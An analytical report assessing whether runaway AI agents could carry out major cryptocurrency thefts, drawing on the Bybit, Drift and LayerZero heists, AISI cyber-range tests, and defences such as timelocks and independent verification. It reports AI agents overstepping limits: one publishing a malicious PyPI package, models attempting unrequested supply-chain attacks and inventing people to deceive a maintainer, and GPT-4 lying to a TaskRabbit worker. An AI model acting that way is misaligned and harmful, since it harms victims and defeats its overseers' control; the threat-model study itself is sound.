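Getting into one computer rarely gives a thief access to the money. The LayerZero attackers had to move from a laptop to the cloud and then to the data servers, and the Binance attackers moved on to two more engineers' machines.

AISI tests this with The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, with two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Mythos had reportedly reached six of ten by AISI's May update and had also become the first model to complete a simulated attack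 on an industrial control system, in about three of ten attempts.

Finishing even two of ten attempts requires great reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that completed the chain 20% of the time would need to pass each step 95% of the time, because 0.95³² is about 0.2. To complete it 60% of the time, it would need to pass each step more than 98% of the time. The steps aren't equally hard, and an agent can retry a step that fails, so these figures describe how often it eventually passes. Still, a small improvement per step, such as from 95% to 98%, can turn occasional success into regular success while barely changing the agent's score on a test of single steps.

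In AISI's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest tasks in a set of 95, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview on the full chain, but neither difference means much.

Two successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The apparent doubling from three successes to six could also be luck, since two sets of ten attempts with the same true success rate, near one in two, would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The evidence is firmer that no model had completed the chain before April 2026 and that two had done so by May.

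The ranges also have few or no defenders, so they show little about stealth, and a real company might have obstacles the test designers didn't think of. But AISI counts only full completions, and a thief doesn't need to take over a whole network; at LayerZero, compromising two data servers was enough.

Moving between machines is therefore rated "done in tests". The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the event most likely to justify a higher rating. The October campaign is a weaker case because the published accounts describe how agents got into web servers but not how far they went afterwards. The test results are several months old, and the trend makes it likely that the best models of late 2026 would do better on the same range.

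### Poisoned packages

Most programs include a lot of code that their authors didn't write. Developers download it in ready-made units called packages from public registries, such as PyPI, the main one for the programming language Python. Anybody can publish there. If a thief gets malicious code into a package, that code runs on the computers of the people who install the package, many of whom are developers.

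Investigators can seldom be sure who published a poisoned package, but Anthropic admitted that one of its Claude models published one in 2026. The model wrote the malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI during one of Anthropic's three incidents. Fifteen real computers ran it before PyPI's automatic checks took it down, according to AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets* (2026).

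An AI agent has already published a malicious package to a real software registry, and strangers' machines ran it. How useful this would be to a thief depends on whose machines they were. Security firms routinely install new packages to inspect them, so some of the 15 machines may not have belonged to developers. Publishing a new package and waiting for strangers to install it is also easier than deceiving a particular person or taking over a package people already trust, and the registry caught this one.

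Taking over trusted software is harder, because its maintainers have to accept the change. In AISI's July incident, the real maintainer refused the agent's code. In September, AISI tested for the same behaviour in simulation, using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. AISI reported that the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

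If both models had the same number of runs, each had at least 48. With 48 runs, Astra would have succeeded 14 times and Sol three times. That gap would be too large to put down to chance, though the success rates would still be rough estimates.

The 29.2% figure reflects both willingness and ability. Nobody had told the model to attack a supplier, so it may not have tried in some of the other runs. An agent that wanted to make money and was willing to steal it might try every time, so in that respect the figure is more likely to understate ability than to overstate it. But the victims were simulated, and simulated maintainers may be easier to fool than the real one who turned down AISI's agent in July. The incident and the simulation were also two months apart and involved models from different developers, and nobody has run the September test against real people.

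Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement said Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra never did. But the system card OpenAI published alongside the announcement includes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. These results could both be correct if the tests gave the model different incentives to exceed its authorization. An outside test in which a model did so is stronger evidence than its developer's claim that it never does.

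Publishing a malicious package is graded "done in the world", and winning control of software that people already trust is "done in tests". After the Kelp DAO thieves got in, they used their control of a supplier's servers to get a payment from one of its customers. That took an understanding of how the two companies' systems fitted together. No published test measures this skill in agents, and it is graded "not shown". AISI's July agent gives little reason to think agents have it, since the project it chose had nothing to do with its goal.

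### What the defenders changed

LayerZero published the longest list of changes. Its verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone, and LayerZero said it would raise its default to three verifiers. The verifier must also compare responses from several independent data sources run by different providers in different places. Kelp DAO moved its bridge from LayerZero to a competitor, Chainlink.

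These measures would have stopped the April theft even if the attackers had got in by the same route, and they work equally well against people and agents. An attacker would have to corrupt several independent verifiers at the same time. If the chance of corrupting one is 20%, the chance of corrupting three unrelated ones is 0.8% (20% × 20% × 20%). Three verifiers that depended on the same cloud company or the same software would give much less protection.

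LayerZero also limited what an attacker can do with a developer's stolen laptop. Developers' logins no longer give administrator rights over the data servers, session keys expire sooner, and the system checks the device again at every administrative request. More than one person must approve any change that widens a login's permissions.

Shorter sessions would probably protect less against an agent than they would have against the people who robbed Kelp DAO. In LayerZero's timeline, 24 days passed between the infection of the developer's computer and the first use of the stolen keys. A key that expired within hours would have been useless by then, unless the attackers had gone back to the laptop for a fresh one. An agent can use a key within seconds of copying it and keep watching the laptop for the next one. The device check should hold up better, as long as the thief has the key but doesn't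 control the laptop. Requiring several people's approval does the most against an agent, because the agent also has to deceive a second employee who expects to be asked and has reason to look closely.

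## Getting people to sign a fraudulent transaction

A multisignature wallet requires several people to approve a transaction, the same rule LayerZero adopted for its logins, so an attacker who deceives one signer still has to deceive the others. Between July 2024 and February 2025, attackers stole a total of about $1.74 billion from the exchanges WazirX and Bybit and the lending platform Radiant Capital. They got around the rule because, at each company, one deception worked on every signer they needed.

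### What a signer sees and what a signer signs

Suppose a payment from a shared wallet needs approval from three of six signers. The wallet software's web page shows each signer the same message *m*, such as "send 13,000 ether to the hot wallet". When a signer clicks to approve, the page sends a message to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and signs with it. An attacker who has tampered with the page can make it display *m* but send the device a different message, *m*′, which the device signs. The shared wallet's smart contract then runs Verify(*Q*, *m*′, *s*) for each signer, finds three valid signatures and carries out *m*′. The blockchain does not record what the page displayed.

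The hardware wallet's own screen often doesn't close this gap. An instruction to a smart contract is a long string of digits and letters, and many devices show only its hash, a short code calculated from the whole message. Changing the message changes the hash, but a signer would notice the swap only if they had worked out the right hash on another computer. People in the industry call approving a transaction they can't read "blind signing".

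If all the signers of a multisignature wallet learn about a payment from the same page, three approvals give little more protection than one, even though the keys are separate.

### Seventeen days at Bybit's supplier

Bybit's signers used a multisignature wallet from Safe, as do hundreds of other organisations. On 4 February 2025 a Safe developer downloaded a programming project disguised as a stock-market simulator, and it infected the developer's Mac. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports this from Safe's findings with the security firm Mandiant. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access. The attackers later wiped their traces, and nobody has published why the developer downloaded the project, though social engineering is likely.

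For about two weeks the attackers explored Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company that delivered Safe's web page to customers. They used stolen session keys, as the Kelp DAO thieves did a year later, and kept to the developer's working hours. *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025) quotes forensic findings that they replaced one of the page's files on 19 February at 15:29 UTC.

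Other customers loaded the same altered page, but it worked normally for them, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*. Sygnia, a security firm Bybit had hired, found that the new code acted only for two addresses, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). One was Bybit's cold wallet, and the other probably belonged to the attackers.

Two days later, Bybit started a transfer from its cold wallet to refill an online wallet. CriptoNoticias reports that Bybit did this whenever the online balance reached a set level, and that this transfer was for about 13,000 ether. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last, using a hardware wallet, after seeing a web address that looked right. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of the wallet's six signers gave valid signatures.

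The message they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers controlled, which let them take everything in it. They took 401,347 ether, about 31 times what the signers had meant to send, as well as other tokens. Curvegrid found that they had emptied the wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks, or a little over two and a half minutes. Two minutes after the fraudulent transaction went through, the attackers put a clean file back on Safe's servers. Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after signing, when his finance chief rang to say that "all of the ethereum is gone", according to a New York Times account in the Oman Observer.

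The FBI blamed TraderTraitor five days after the theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

This account is better supported than most. Bybit (2025) reports that Sygnia and Verichains, two firms it hired, found no break-in at Bybit. Bybit had an interest in that finding, but Safe, which had the opposite interest, admitted that the attack came through its developer's machine. Sygnia could also compare copies of the page that public web archives had saved at different times, and these showed the file changing and changing back, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The attackers could not erase their traces in the archives as they could at Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stresses that outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts or source code, which is consistent with this account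 because the attackers changed the page Safe delivered, not the source code behind it.

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) and several researchers quoted in the press attributed it to malware on the signers' own computers. Later evidence showed that the attackers had instead infected the computer of one developer at a supplier, which is a much smaller job than infecting those of three particular signers.

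### Why careful signers might still have missed it

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025), by Rivas, Santos and Sanz of the security firm NCC Group, concludes from the altered code that the Safe page probably showed each signer the intended payment, because the code restored the original details after every signature. The hardware wallets received the fraudulent message, but it differed from a genuine one only in values that few people can read. Bybit had also approved a genuine transaction of the same unusual type on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the type might have found it familiar.

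Communications of the ACM reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices. They were probably careless, but even a careful signer would have needed specialist knowledge or a second computer to verify them.

Three or four months before the theft, Bybit's staff had also noticed that Safe didn't work properly with the exchange's own security systems. "We should have upgraded and moved away from Safe," Zhou later said, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. Nobody has shown that doing so would have stopped the theft.

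### WazirX and Radiant Capital

On 18 July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million from a wallet it ran with Liminal, a custody software company. Five of the wallet's six signers worked for WazirX and one for Liminal. Both companies accept that the signers approved something they hadn't intended, but each blames the other.

WazirX blamed a mismatch between what Liminal's page displayed and what the transaction contained. Liminal replied that the attackers had already breached three WazirX wallets, according to CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other* (2024). In August, WazirX quoted Mandiant, which had examined the three laptops used for signing, as saying it "did not identify evidence of compromise", according to Fortune India. Liminal objected that WazirX hadn't disclosed the scope or method of the review. Inc42 reports that a third-party review then cleared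 Liminal's platform.

Each company cited a review that supported its own side, so the reviews don't settle the dispute. Finding no trace of an intruder on a laptop is weak evidence that it wasn't compromised, since the attackers at Safe removed their traces. Other thefts don't settle the dispute either. The Bybit theft resembles WazirX's account, in which a supplier's page was at fault, while the Radiant theft resembles Liminal's.

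Radiant lost about $50 million in October 2024. That December it confirmed that a North Korean hacker posing as a former contractor had sent its staff a malicious file over Telegram, according to The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025). On the day of the theft, the developers' infected laptops displayed the usual Safe page while their hardware wallets signed a different transaction, which gave the attackers ownership of the contracts that held Radiant's money.

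Radiant said that its developers had also simulated the transactions by running them on a copy of the blockchain, and that the results looked normal. A simulation only tests the transaction it is given, so if an infected laptop supplies the innocent version, the result will look normal.

Liminal argues that the two thefts used the same method, since both involved three signers with hardware wallets, mismatched signatures and transactions that failed with errors. The comparison helps Liminal because the infected machines at Radiant belonged to the signers. If Liminal is right about the errors, though, the signers saw a warning sign and mistook it for a glitch.

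### Which of these skills agents have

The attackers deceived Bybit's signers without talking to them. Evidence that agents can persuade strangers therefore helps in judging whether agents could reach Safe's developer, but it has little relevance to this step, which depended on four other skills.

| Skill | What the Bybit thieves did | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the payment routine | Learned which wallet paid which, and what a normal request looked like | Inferred from agents' ability to research people and find their way through unfamiliar systems |
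| Writing software that deceives on one occasion | Altered a page so that it misbehaved for one customer | Inferred from coding ability |
| Timing | Worked in the developer's hours, planted the code two days ahead and removed it within minutes | Shown in part: an agent planned a delay to make a deception look natural |
| Deceiving the signers at the first attempt | Obtained three signatures on one transfer | Not shown |

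Much of the payment routine was public. Anyone can look up a wallet's past transactions, including the one of 14 January, and see how often the wallet pays out and in what form. An agent that can write programs can collect and sort these records. It is less clear whether an agent would know which details matter to a signer, and the records don't show how closely the signers check each transaction.

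The deceptive software was short enough that NCC Group's copy of the altered portion would fit on half a page. Taylor Moynahan, who leads security at the wallet company MetaMask, told The Block on the day of the theft that the script wasn't clever but was custom-made for these signers. Agents that found and exploited subtle weaknesses in web servers could very probably write something of that length, though this is an inference, since the October campaign didn't require it. The harder part was making the script fit a large, unfamiliar product so closely that nobody at Safe or among its customers noticed for two days.

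Bybit set the hour of the theft, because the attackers' code ran only when Bybit started a transfer. This casts doubt on Crystal Intelligence's claim that the attackers deliberately struck as the working day ended in the United Arab Emirates, when few staff were around. The attackers had to judge only when to plant the code and how to avoid attention until it ran. AISI's runaway agent showed some of this judgement in July, when it planned to hold back the reply from a reviewer it had invented.

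That incident is also the nearest thing to a test of deceiving an approver, because a maintainer approves code changes much as a signer approves payments. Approval was easier to get from Bybit's signers in one respect, because they couldn't read what they were approving, while the maintainer who rejected the agent's code could read all of it. AISI's September simulation of supply-chain attacks didn't include anyone approving payments.

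### One attempt

Consider two agents, one of which succeeds at a difficult task once in five attempts and the other nine times in ten. Given 20 independent attempts, the weaker agent has a 98.8% chance of succeeding at least once, so a test that asks whether a model has ever done the task will rate the two almost equally. Given one attempt, the stronger agent is four and a half times as likely to succeed. Peak skill is enough when retries are free, and reliability matters when they aren't. (Time horizons are shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50% for the same reason.)

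Earlier in a theft, attackers can often fail and try again. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) describes two break-ins that Mandiant responded to between mid-2024 and early 2025, both by the group behind the Bybit theft. Requests for a second proof of identity stopped the intruders several times even though they had valid passwords or keys, and employees refused every fake login request. Each time, the intruders kept their foothold and found another way. Both companies lost several million dollars.

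A failed attempt to get a signature can end the operation. If a signer at Bybit had asked why the device showed something odd, Safe would probably have found the altered file, and the attackers would have lost 17 days' work and their access to every other Safe customer. They would have needed another supplier or another way in to try again.

The thieves reduced this risk by practising. The second address in their code was probably their own wallet, for testing, and The Block reported an apparent dry run two days before the theft. Trail of Bits regards the WazirX, Radiant and Bybit thefts as uses of one method that the attackers refined each time. In one of Mandiant's two cases, the attackers also replaced a website's files to trigger a transaction from a particular organisation's wallet. Google Cloud doesn't name the victim, and the loss was far smaller than Bybit's. If this was a separate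 theft, the group had more practice than is publicly known.

An agent could rehearse the technical part in the same way, and much faster. But neither an agent nor a person can rehearse how the real signers will react, so agents' monthly progress in coding helps with this step less than one might expect, unless it lets them build a deception with nothing for a signer to notice.

Signers may hardly ever notice that a transaction is fraudulent. At least nine people approved fraudulent transactions in these three thefts, if Liminal is right that three people signed in each of the other two, and none of them stopped the payment in time. These cases can't give a success rate, though, since attempts that failed because a signer looked closely rarely make the news.

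### Checking the transaction somewhere else

Michael Lewellen of the security firm Blockaid told DL News that companies should check the message independently of the web page that presents it. A signer would load the message onto a separate computer that runs another supplier's software, and read in plain words what the message would do. Bybit's signers would have seen that the message would replace the wallet's program.

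The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends simulating transactions before signing, which works only if the simulation receives the message the device is about to sign. Trail of Bits recommends signing on isolated machines, which could have helped at Radiant, where the laptops were infected. At Bybit the signers' computers were clean, so an isolated machine would have helped only if it didn't rely on Safe's web page.

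A stronger version removes the need for signers to judge a transaction by reading a string of digits. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules, and a simpler wallet program that can make only ordinary payments. Safe now rejects a request when the signature doesn't match the transaction details it receives. This blocks the trick used at Bybit, but attackers who control the page could still alter what it displays.

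An independent check, like a second verifier on a bridge, forces attackers, whether people or AI agents, to compromise two unrelated systems in time for the same transfer. The extra work burdens a team of a dozen people more than an agent that can run in many copies, but copies don't help if there is no way into the second system.

### Delays

According to The Block, Safe said that Bybit could have used timelocks, which hold back changes to a wallet for a set period after the signers approve them. Delaying every payment would be a nuisance for an exchange refilling its hot wallet. But a delay only on changes to the wallet's program would barely affect ordinary business, and it would have caught this theft because the fraudulent message disguised such a change.

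Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, says its automated monitoring flagged the Bybit transaction as it happened. Even if it did, the warning was of little use because the wallet was emptied in under three minutes. If the transaction had been delayed by a day, a warning or a puzzled employee would have had time to stop it. Zhou heard about the theft within about half an hour, but that was because the money was gone, and a pending change is harder to notice.

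Delays take away an agent's biggest advantage, its speed. They are less effective against an attacker who can wait, and an agent can wait without getting bored or needing to be paid. But waiting leaves the fraudulent request on a public blockchain, where anyone can inspect it, so the attacker would have to mislead the company's monitoring as well as its signers throughout the delay.

### Limits

If the wallet had let the signers approve only a payment of the size they saw, Bybit would have lost about 13,000 ether, or 3% of the 401,347 it did lose. A cap written into the wallet's program would have disappeared along with the program, so a limit also needs a delay on changes to keep signers from removing it by mistake. Splitting the money among several cold wallets also limits the loss, provided that the wallets don't all use the same supplier's page.

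A human team that spends weeks on each theft might not bother with a wallet that yields a thirtieth as much, but an agent whose attempts cost little has less reason to skip it. At the ether price on the day of the theft, 13,000 ether was worth about $36 million, more than 160 times the typical hack of early 2026. Limits would therefore do a good deal to prevent a record loss but very little to stop a runaway agent from covering its costs.

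### The grade

Getting people to sign a fraudulent transaction is graded "not shown". The persuasion and phishing studies, AISI's cyber ranges and the July incident didn't include anyone approving a payment, and the real approver AISI's agent tried hardest to deceive turned it down. Current agents could probably write the software, but it is uncertain whether one would get everything right when it had only one chance.

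A convincing test would give an agent control of a supplier's page and have it try to deceive trained signers who had agreed to take part but didn't know when the attempt would come. Each trial would need new signers and allow one attempt. If the agent succeeded in all 14 of 14 trials, its true success rate would very probably be above 80%, since an agent with an 80% success rate would do this less than 5% of the time. Three successes in ten would also matter, but mainly if the agent could try another company after each failure.

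An agent doesn't have to deceive anyone at this step if software signs transactions automatically, as it did for Binance's hot wallets. A "not shown" for this skill is therefore much more reassuring about cold wallets than about hot ones.

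## Steps that used a face, a meeting or an accomplice

The thieves who took $285 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April 2026 also got signers to approve transactions they didn't understand. They had first sent people to meet Drift's staff repeatedly at conferences in several countries. TRM Labs thinks these meetings may be unprecedented in North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts. An AI agent can't go to a conference, so if large thefts come to depend on meetings like these, agents won't be able to commit them alone.

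### Six months with a trading firm

The main account is a statement that Drift (2026) issued in April. In about autumn 2025, a group approached Drift's contributors, the people who work on the platform, at a major cryptocurrency conference. They said they were a quantitative trading firm, which trades by mathematical rules, and wanted to connect their business to Drift. Over the next six months they sought out particular contributors at more conferences. They knew how Drift worked, and their professional backgrounds checked out when people looked into them.

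Between conferences they talked to contributors in a Telegram group, mostly about trading strategies. In December and January they opened a vault, a pool of funds that follows its own strategy, on Drift. To do this they filled in a form about the strategy and attended working sessions, and they also deposited more than $1 million. Contributors met them again in February and March. Throughout, the firm shared links to projects and apps it claimed to be building, as real trading firms do.

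Drift thinks it may have been infected through two contributors. One had copied the firm's code, and the other had downloaded a test version of what the firm called its wallet app. These findings are preliminary, and the firm's chats and malicious software disappeared just as the theft began.

TRM Labs reports that between 23 and 30 March the attackers induced members of Drift's council of signers to approve transactions that would stay valid indefinitely. On Solana, the blockchain that Drift runs on, a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds if the network hasn't confirmed it, but a feature meant for offline signing can remove that limit. On 27 March Drift happened to move the council to a new arrangement, in which two of five signers were enough and changes took effect without a delay. On 1 April the attackers used the stored approvals and emptied the platform in 31 withdrawals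 over about 12 minutes.

At Bybit the signing and the theft happened at the same time, so the thieves had one chance. The Drift thieves had their approvals up to nine days early and could check that they had enough before doing anything visible. A delay on changes would have removed much of that advantage. Neither account explains what the signers thought they were approving, though TRM says the transactions looked routine. The trading firm may therefore have helped get the approvals, or may only have helped infect the contributors' devices.

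### What the meetings gained

As far as Drift has said, nothing harmful changed hands at the conferences. The code and the app reached contributors online. The meetings gave the thieves two advantages that messages might not have. Contributors could see that the firm had real people who could talk knowledgeably about trading, which correspondence can't prove. The thieves could also approach people they had chosen without sending the kind of unexpected message that security training teaches people to distrust.

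The strategy discussions, the form and the deposit could all have happened without a meeting. The deposit may have been as persuasive as the meetings, since few people expect a thief to hand over a million dollars first. It was less than 0.4% of what the thieves took, but a runaway agent starting with nothing would find it harder to raise, because it equals the proceeds of nearly five typical hacks of early 2026.

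The closest comparison is the October 2024 theft from Radiant Capital, in which a message from someone posing as a former contractor started a $50 million theft. Drift's investigators concluded with medium-high confidence that the same attackers were responsible for both thefts. In June, however, Drift said that the security firm Mandiant had conclusively blamed a North Korean group it calls UNC6862, which has ties to other state hackers, according to SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update* (2026). If one team did carry out both thefts, it stole from Radiant without meetings but used them against Drift 18 months later. Staff may have grown warier of strangers online, or the difference may lie in the cover story, because the Radiant impostor posed as somebody the staff already knew, while the trading firm had to build a reputation.

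The meetings therefore probably made the theft more likely, perhaps much more likely, but nobody has shown that it depended on them. Contributors who routinely opened links from trading firms might have opened these even without the meetings.

### Video calls with recorded faces

The Binance thieves only had to show a face on a screen. At least one of their fake interviews was probably a live conversation, which seems to require either a person or a very good deepfake (an AI-made imitation of somebody's face or voice). Another North Korean group has found an easier way to show a victim a trusted face.

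The FBI alert *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (12 November 2026) describes a scheme the bureau calls FaceStealer. The hackers take over the messaging account of someone the target knows and invite the target to a video call on an imitation of a well-known meeting service. There they play a webcam recording of the acquaintance, often alongside recordings of other people. Because a recording can't answer questions, the impostor reports a technical fault and types instructions for a supposed fix that installs malware. Meanwhile, the fake meeting page records the target's webcam, and the hackers can use that recording to impersonate the target in later calls.

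The FBI says the scheme earned more than $400 million in 18 months. That month the FBI and the Justice Department seized the cloud systems behind it and more than 900 webcam videos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI disrupts crypto theft scheme by North Korean hacking group* (2026). Recording starts when the target clicks the meeting link, so the videos may include people who closed the page before installing anything. The FBI hasn't said how many targets refused the invitation, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

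Of the 100 targets that the security firm Arctic Wolf identified in April, 80% worked in cryptocurrency or related fields and 45% were chief executives or founders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Target Crypto Firms with ClickFix and AI-Made Zoom Lures* (2026). In the intrusion that Arctic Wolf investigated most closely, about five months passed between first contact and the attack, nearly as long as the Drift operation. Biometric Update's *North Korean hackers steal faces for crypto fraud and cyberattacks* reports that by November Arctic Wolf had found material aimed at 677 people.

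The FBI also says that earlier this year the group got a maintainer of an important JavaScript library into a fake meeting with at least one person the maintainer recognised. Daily Caller News Foundation's *FBI Pulls Plug On North Korean ‘FaceStealer’ Scheme* reports that the maintainer downloaded the malware. AISI's runaway agent, which had only invented people and text, failed to win over a maintainer. The cases differ too much for a fair comparison, but they suggest that people trust a familiar face and a hijacked account more than an invented colleague.

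An agent could probably run a FaceStealer call better than a job interview. It would have to imitate a known person's writing, using that person's chat history, and play a video. The hard part would be getting the first account and the first recording. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI hasn't been able to identify the scheme's first victim, so nobody knows how the hackers got them. It also quotes an FBI agent who said it was unclear whether the thieves used FaceStealer on Binance. The Binance engineer's interviews don't look much like a FaceStealer call, since they took several conversations with a stranger.

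### How good live imitation has become

North Korean operators also alter their faces and voices in real time. The security firm ESET found North Korean workers swapping in another person's face during live job interviews, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes contributing to North Korea’s war chest*. Microsoft found three groups using voice-changing software to hide their accents in remote interviews, according to ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone*. In all these cases a person listened, spoke and moved, and the software changed only how that person looked or sounded.

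The other documented uses also relied on people. The Hacker News' *BlueNoroff Zoom Phishing Kit Profiles Crypto Wallets Before Malware Delivery* (2026), citing research by the security firm JUMPSEC, reports that a group running the same kind of fake meeting showed victims AI-made headshots laid over body movements from earlier recordings, while an operator controlled each meeting by hand. CoinGeek's *Google* reports that another victim told Mandiant a chief executive on a call had looked like a deepfake, but Mandiant couldn't verify that anyone had used AI. The FBI says FaceStealer's operators have begun to make deepfakes of famous people in the industry but still rely overwhelmingly on genuine recordings. Their continued use of recordings is only moderate evidence that live deepfakes aren't yet both cheap and convincing, because genuine recordings are free once the hackers have them.

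Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, found that people still controlled the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy. By October, the company's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. Neither report describes an agent conducting a call by itself.

An agent playing the fake chief executive at Binance would have needed to generate the face, the voice and the conversation at once, without a human actor. Companies already sell talking avatars that answer by voice in real time, mostly for sales and customer service, where customers know or soon guess that they are talking to software. Fooling a wary engineer for half an hour is harder, and nobody has published a test of it.

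In July 2025, the FBI (2025) gave employers some simple defences against fraudulent North Korean job applicants. One, quoted in KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes*, is to ask the applicant to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video malfunction. The tip may already be out of date, and it is harder for an applicant to use, because an engineer hoping for a job offer would find it awkward to ask a chief executive to wave.

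### Who turns the coins into money

Software moved the Binance money from wallet to wallet, and Elliptic thinks people wrote and supervised the scripts. North Korea relies on people to exchange stolen coins for dollars or goods, because a script can't make anybody accept them. Chinese intermediaries, for example, took over the laundering after the Kelp DAO theft. The Justice Department has also charged a North Korean representative named Sim with conspiring with over-the-counter traders, who buy and sell cryptocurrency privately, to turn stolen funds into goods for the country. These are allegations, but they illustrate what middlemen contribute and an agent lacks, which is legal identities, bank accounts, suppliers and a willingness to risk arrest.

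A runaway agent might not need most of these accomplices. It would mainly be buying computing power, and it could buy a few hundred thousand dollars' worth with cryptocurrency, without a launderer, from a seller who didn't check where the coins came from. Spending billions would be harder, because the companies that can supply that much computing know who their large customers are, and tracing firms would publish the addresses of the stolen money within hours. The shortage of accomplices would therefore limit what an agent could do with a record theft much more than it would threaten the agent's survival.

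The victim's loss doesn't depend on whether the thief can launder the money. An agent that stole $6 billion from an exchange and could never spend it would harm the exchange as much as a thief with launderers waiting, apart from any funds the token issuers froze.

### Why so much more was frozen after Binance

Companies and governments have stopped very different shares of the money from three of the large thefts.

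| Theft | Loss | Amount frozen | Share | What the thieves mostly took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | about $44 million | about 3% | Ether |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292 million | about $75 million | 26% | A token that represents ether |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | $2.7–2.9 billion | 43–46% | Dollar tokens, ether and bitcoin |

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave the Bybit share in early March 2025, and the amount follows from it. The Kelp DAO figure comes from TRM Labs. For Binance, the lower amount comes from Greig and the higher one from the Justice Department. According to Townhall's *DOJ Moves to Seize $1.1 Billion in Crypto* (2026), the department said in late November that it had assisted in freezing, seizing or returning more than $2.9 billion. That total may include money already returned to Binance.

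Most of the rise from 3% to about 44% reflects what the thieves took rather than better work by defenders. Tether's and Circle's dollar tokens accounted for more than four fifths of the Binance freezes, whereas Bybit's thieves had taken mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Two Justice Department officials have credited fast cooperation between government and industry, which surely helped, but the same cooperation in 2025 could have frozen little of what was stolen from Bybit.

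Some ether can be frozen, though, depending on where it is held. The Kelp DAO thieves left 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, and Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers to freeze it. TRM calls leaving the money there almost inexplicable, and it was an expensive mistake for a team with years of practice. Arbitrum was also among the organisations that froze Binance funds, according to Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*.

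An agent might avoid such mistakes or make worse ones. Moving money quickly and keeping track of thousands of wallets are routine programming tasks, which agents do well. But no published test has had an agent move a large sum while issuers and tracing firms try to stop it.

### Could an agent hire or deceive stand-ins?

The people who met Drift's contributors weren't North Korean. Drift believes North Korea used third parties for the meetings, and describes their identities as fully constructed, with employment histories and professional networks. Michael Barnhart of DTEX, whose firm had people involved in the investigation, gives a different account in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026). He says there were three front people, and that those close to the findings think two of them didn't realise what they were part of. He says the third probably infected Drift on purpose,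 because that man wiped his Telegram accounts afterwards. Barnhart compares the case to the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, in which two women believed they were on a prank show.

Barnhart's account is second-hand, and wiping a Telegram account is weak evidence of guilt, since someone frightened by news of the theft might do the same. His account is also hard to reconcile with Drift's, because someone who thinks the job is genuine wouldn't need an invented career. Perhaps some of the front people thought the job was genuine and others didn't.

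Whether the front people knew about the scheme matters for judging what an agent could do alone. If two of the three were dupes, an agent that hired them by message to represent a company it had invented would still have acted without an accomplice. The third man, if he knew, would count as an accomplice, but an agent may not have needed him, since it can send a malicious link itself.

Agents have used human workers on a small scale. The best-known case dates from 2023, when evaluators from the organisation now called METR tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the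 model, so it was far from unaided, although people often cite the case as an AI hiring a human.

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model could email staff at a partner company, Andon Labs, who restocked the shelves when it asked. The experiment provided these workers, so the model didn't have to find them or win their trust. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person.

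Plenty of people will do odd jobs for employers they know little about. The Justice Department announced that four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker had pleaded guilty in cases over North Korean schemes that include remote work under false identities. It has also warned Americans who host "laptop farms", collections of employers' computers that make a worker abroad appear to be in the United States. According to the FBI's 2025 guidance, sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the job. Google Cloud reported that in a separate extortion campaign, people posing as IT technicians walked into offices to copy data.

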